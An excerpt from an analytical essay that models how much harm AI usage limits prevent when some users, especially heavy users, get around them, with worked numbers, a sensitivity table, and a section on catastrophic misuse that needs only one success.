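The people who stay make up 1 − *u* of the group, and each still suffers 1 − *e* of the earlier harm. Those who leave make up *u*, and each suffers *d* times the earlier harm. Adding the two parts, weighting them by the group's share of the harm and summing over all groups gives the share that remains:

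$$R=\sum_{\text{groups}} h\,\big[(1-u)(1-e)+u\,d\big]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary users are 99% of people and account for 40% of the harm, while heavy users are 1% and account for 60%. About 2% of ordinary users and half of heavy users get around the limit. In both groups, the limit prevents 80% of the harm among those who stay within it, and the hazard for those who get around it is 1.5 times what it was before.

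Ordinary users: 0.4 × (0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 0.09

Heavy users: 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.51

Overall, *R* is about 0.60, so the limit removes only 40% of the harm. Yet average uptake is about 2.5%. A developer that knew only this average and applied it to everyone would calculate an *R* of 0.23 and believe the limit had removed 77% of the harm.

The result depends strongly on what heavy users do and where they go. This table shows the share of harm that remains as those two factors change and the other numbers stay the same.

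| Uptake among heavy users | Outside half as hazardous (*d* = 0.5) | Equally hazardous (*d* = 1) | More hazardous (*d* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 29% | 45% | 60% |
| 80% | 35% | 59% | 83% |

If the outside is safer, as open-source insulin systems were for many people who had only an ordinary pump, a high uptake does little damage. If it is more hazardous, a limit can leave a group worse off than before. This happens when

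$$u>\frac{e}{e+d-1}$$

With *e* = 0.8 and *d* = 1.5, the threshold is 0.8 / 1.3, or about 62%. In the bottom right of the table, heavy users suffer 24% more harm than without the limit, but total harm still falls because ordinary users benefit.

A milder limit can therefore work better than a strict one. Suppose a milder limit drives away only 10% of heavy users but prevents only 50% of the harm among those who stay. With the other numbers from the first example, *R* is 0.57, slightly better than the strict limit's 0.60. A break reminder might work better than a hard cap if it drove away fewer of the people at greatest risk.

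The formula assumes that the people who leave a group were at average risk within it. If the most attached or most distressed heavy users are the most likely to leave, the true *R* is higher. The formula also leaves out any benefit people lose when they accept the limit. The hardest numbers to find are *d* and the value of *u* for small groups, since nobody has good data on either for AI workarounds. A developer can still try a range of values, and if the limit looks useful only when heavy users stay, it can start by measuring how many of them leave.

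### Harms that need only one success

The share of harm that remains is a poor guide when one person can cause a catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 people try to use a model for a devastating attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000}>99.99\%$$

Suppose a limit makes 95% of the 10,000 people give up. If each of the remaining 500 has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 39%. To bring that down to 1%, the limit would have to stop all but about ten people. If the 500 who persist are the most capable, and each has a 1% chance of success, the overall chance is back above 99%.

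These calculations assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, but many misusers would copy the same public method. In the extreme case, the method works for all 10,000 people or for none, and the chance of any success is only 0.1%. The expected number of successful attacks is still ten, because the method would produce 10,000 of them if it worked. Sharing can also raise the risk if the first person to succeed publishes instructions that improve everyone else's chances, or lower it if the developer notices the method early and blocks it.

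The EU code has terms for both kinds of risk. A "reach-dependent" risk grows with the number of people a model reaches, while a risk has "asymmetric impact" if a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage. Some risks fit both descriptions. Fraud does more damage as more people attempt it, but one capable fraudster can also have thousands of victims.

### Matching limits to risks

Limits in the app are well suited to harms that build up across many users and fall mostly on the users themselves, such as all-night conversations or a memory feature that reinforces someone's false beliefs. They are much less suitable when a small, strongly attached group suffers most of the harm and can switch to a more dangerous alternative, and they do little against determined attackers.

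Training is a suitable response to harms that continue after people leave the app, because it lowers *d* for everyone who keeps using the same model elsewhere.

When a single successful workaround is enough to cause harm, the developer of a hosted model should enforce its limits on the server, where it can look for the same workaround across many accounts, and check who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities. Even these limits have to be extremely reliable, and they lose much of their value once an open-weight model has the same capabilities. Account terms help mainly against businesses that would lose something by breaking them, such as a company reselling access to a companion without safeguards.

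The safety buffer matters most for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw such a model if a new scaffold makes it more dangerous than expected.
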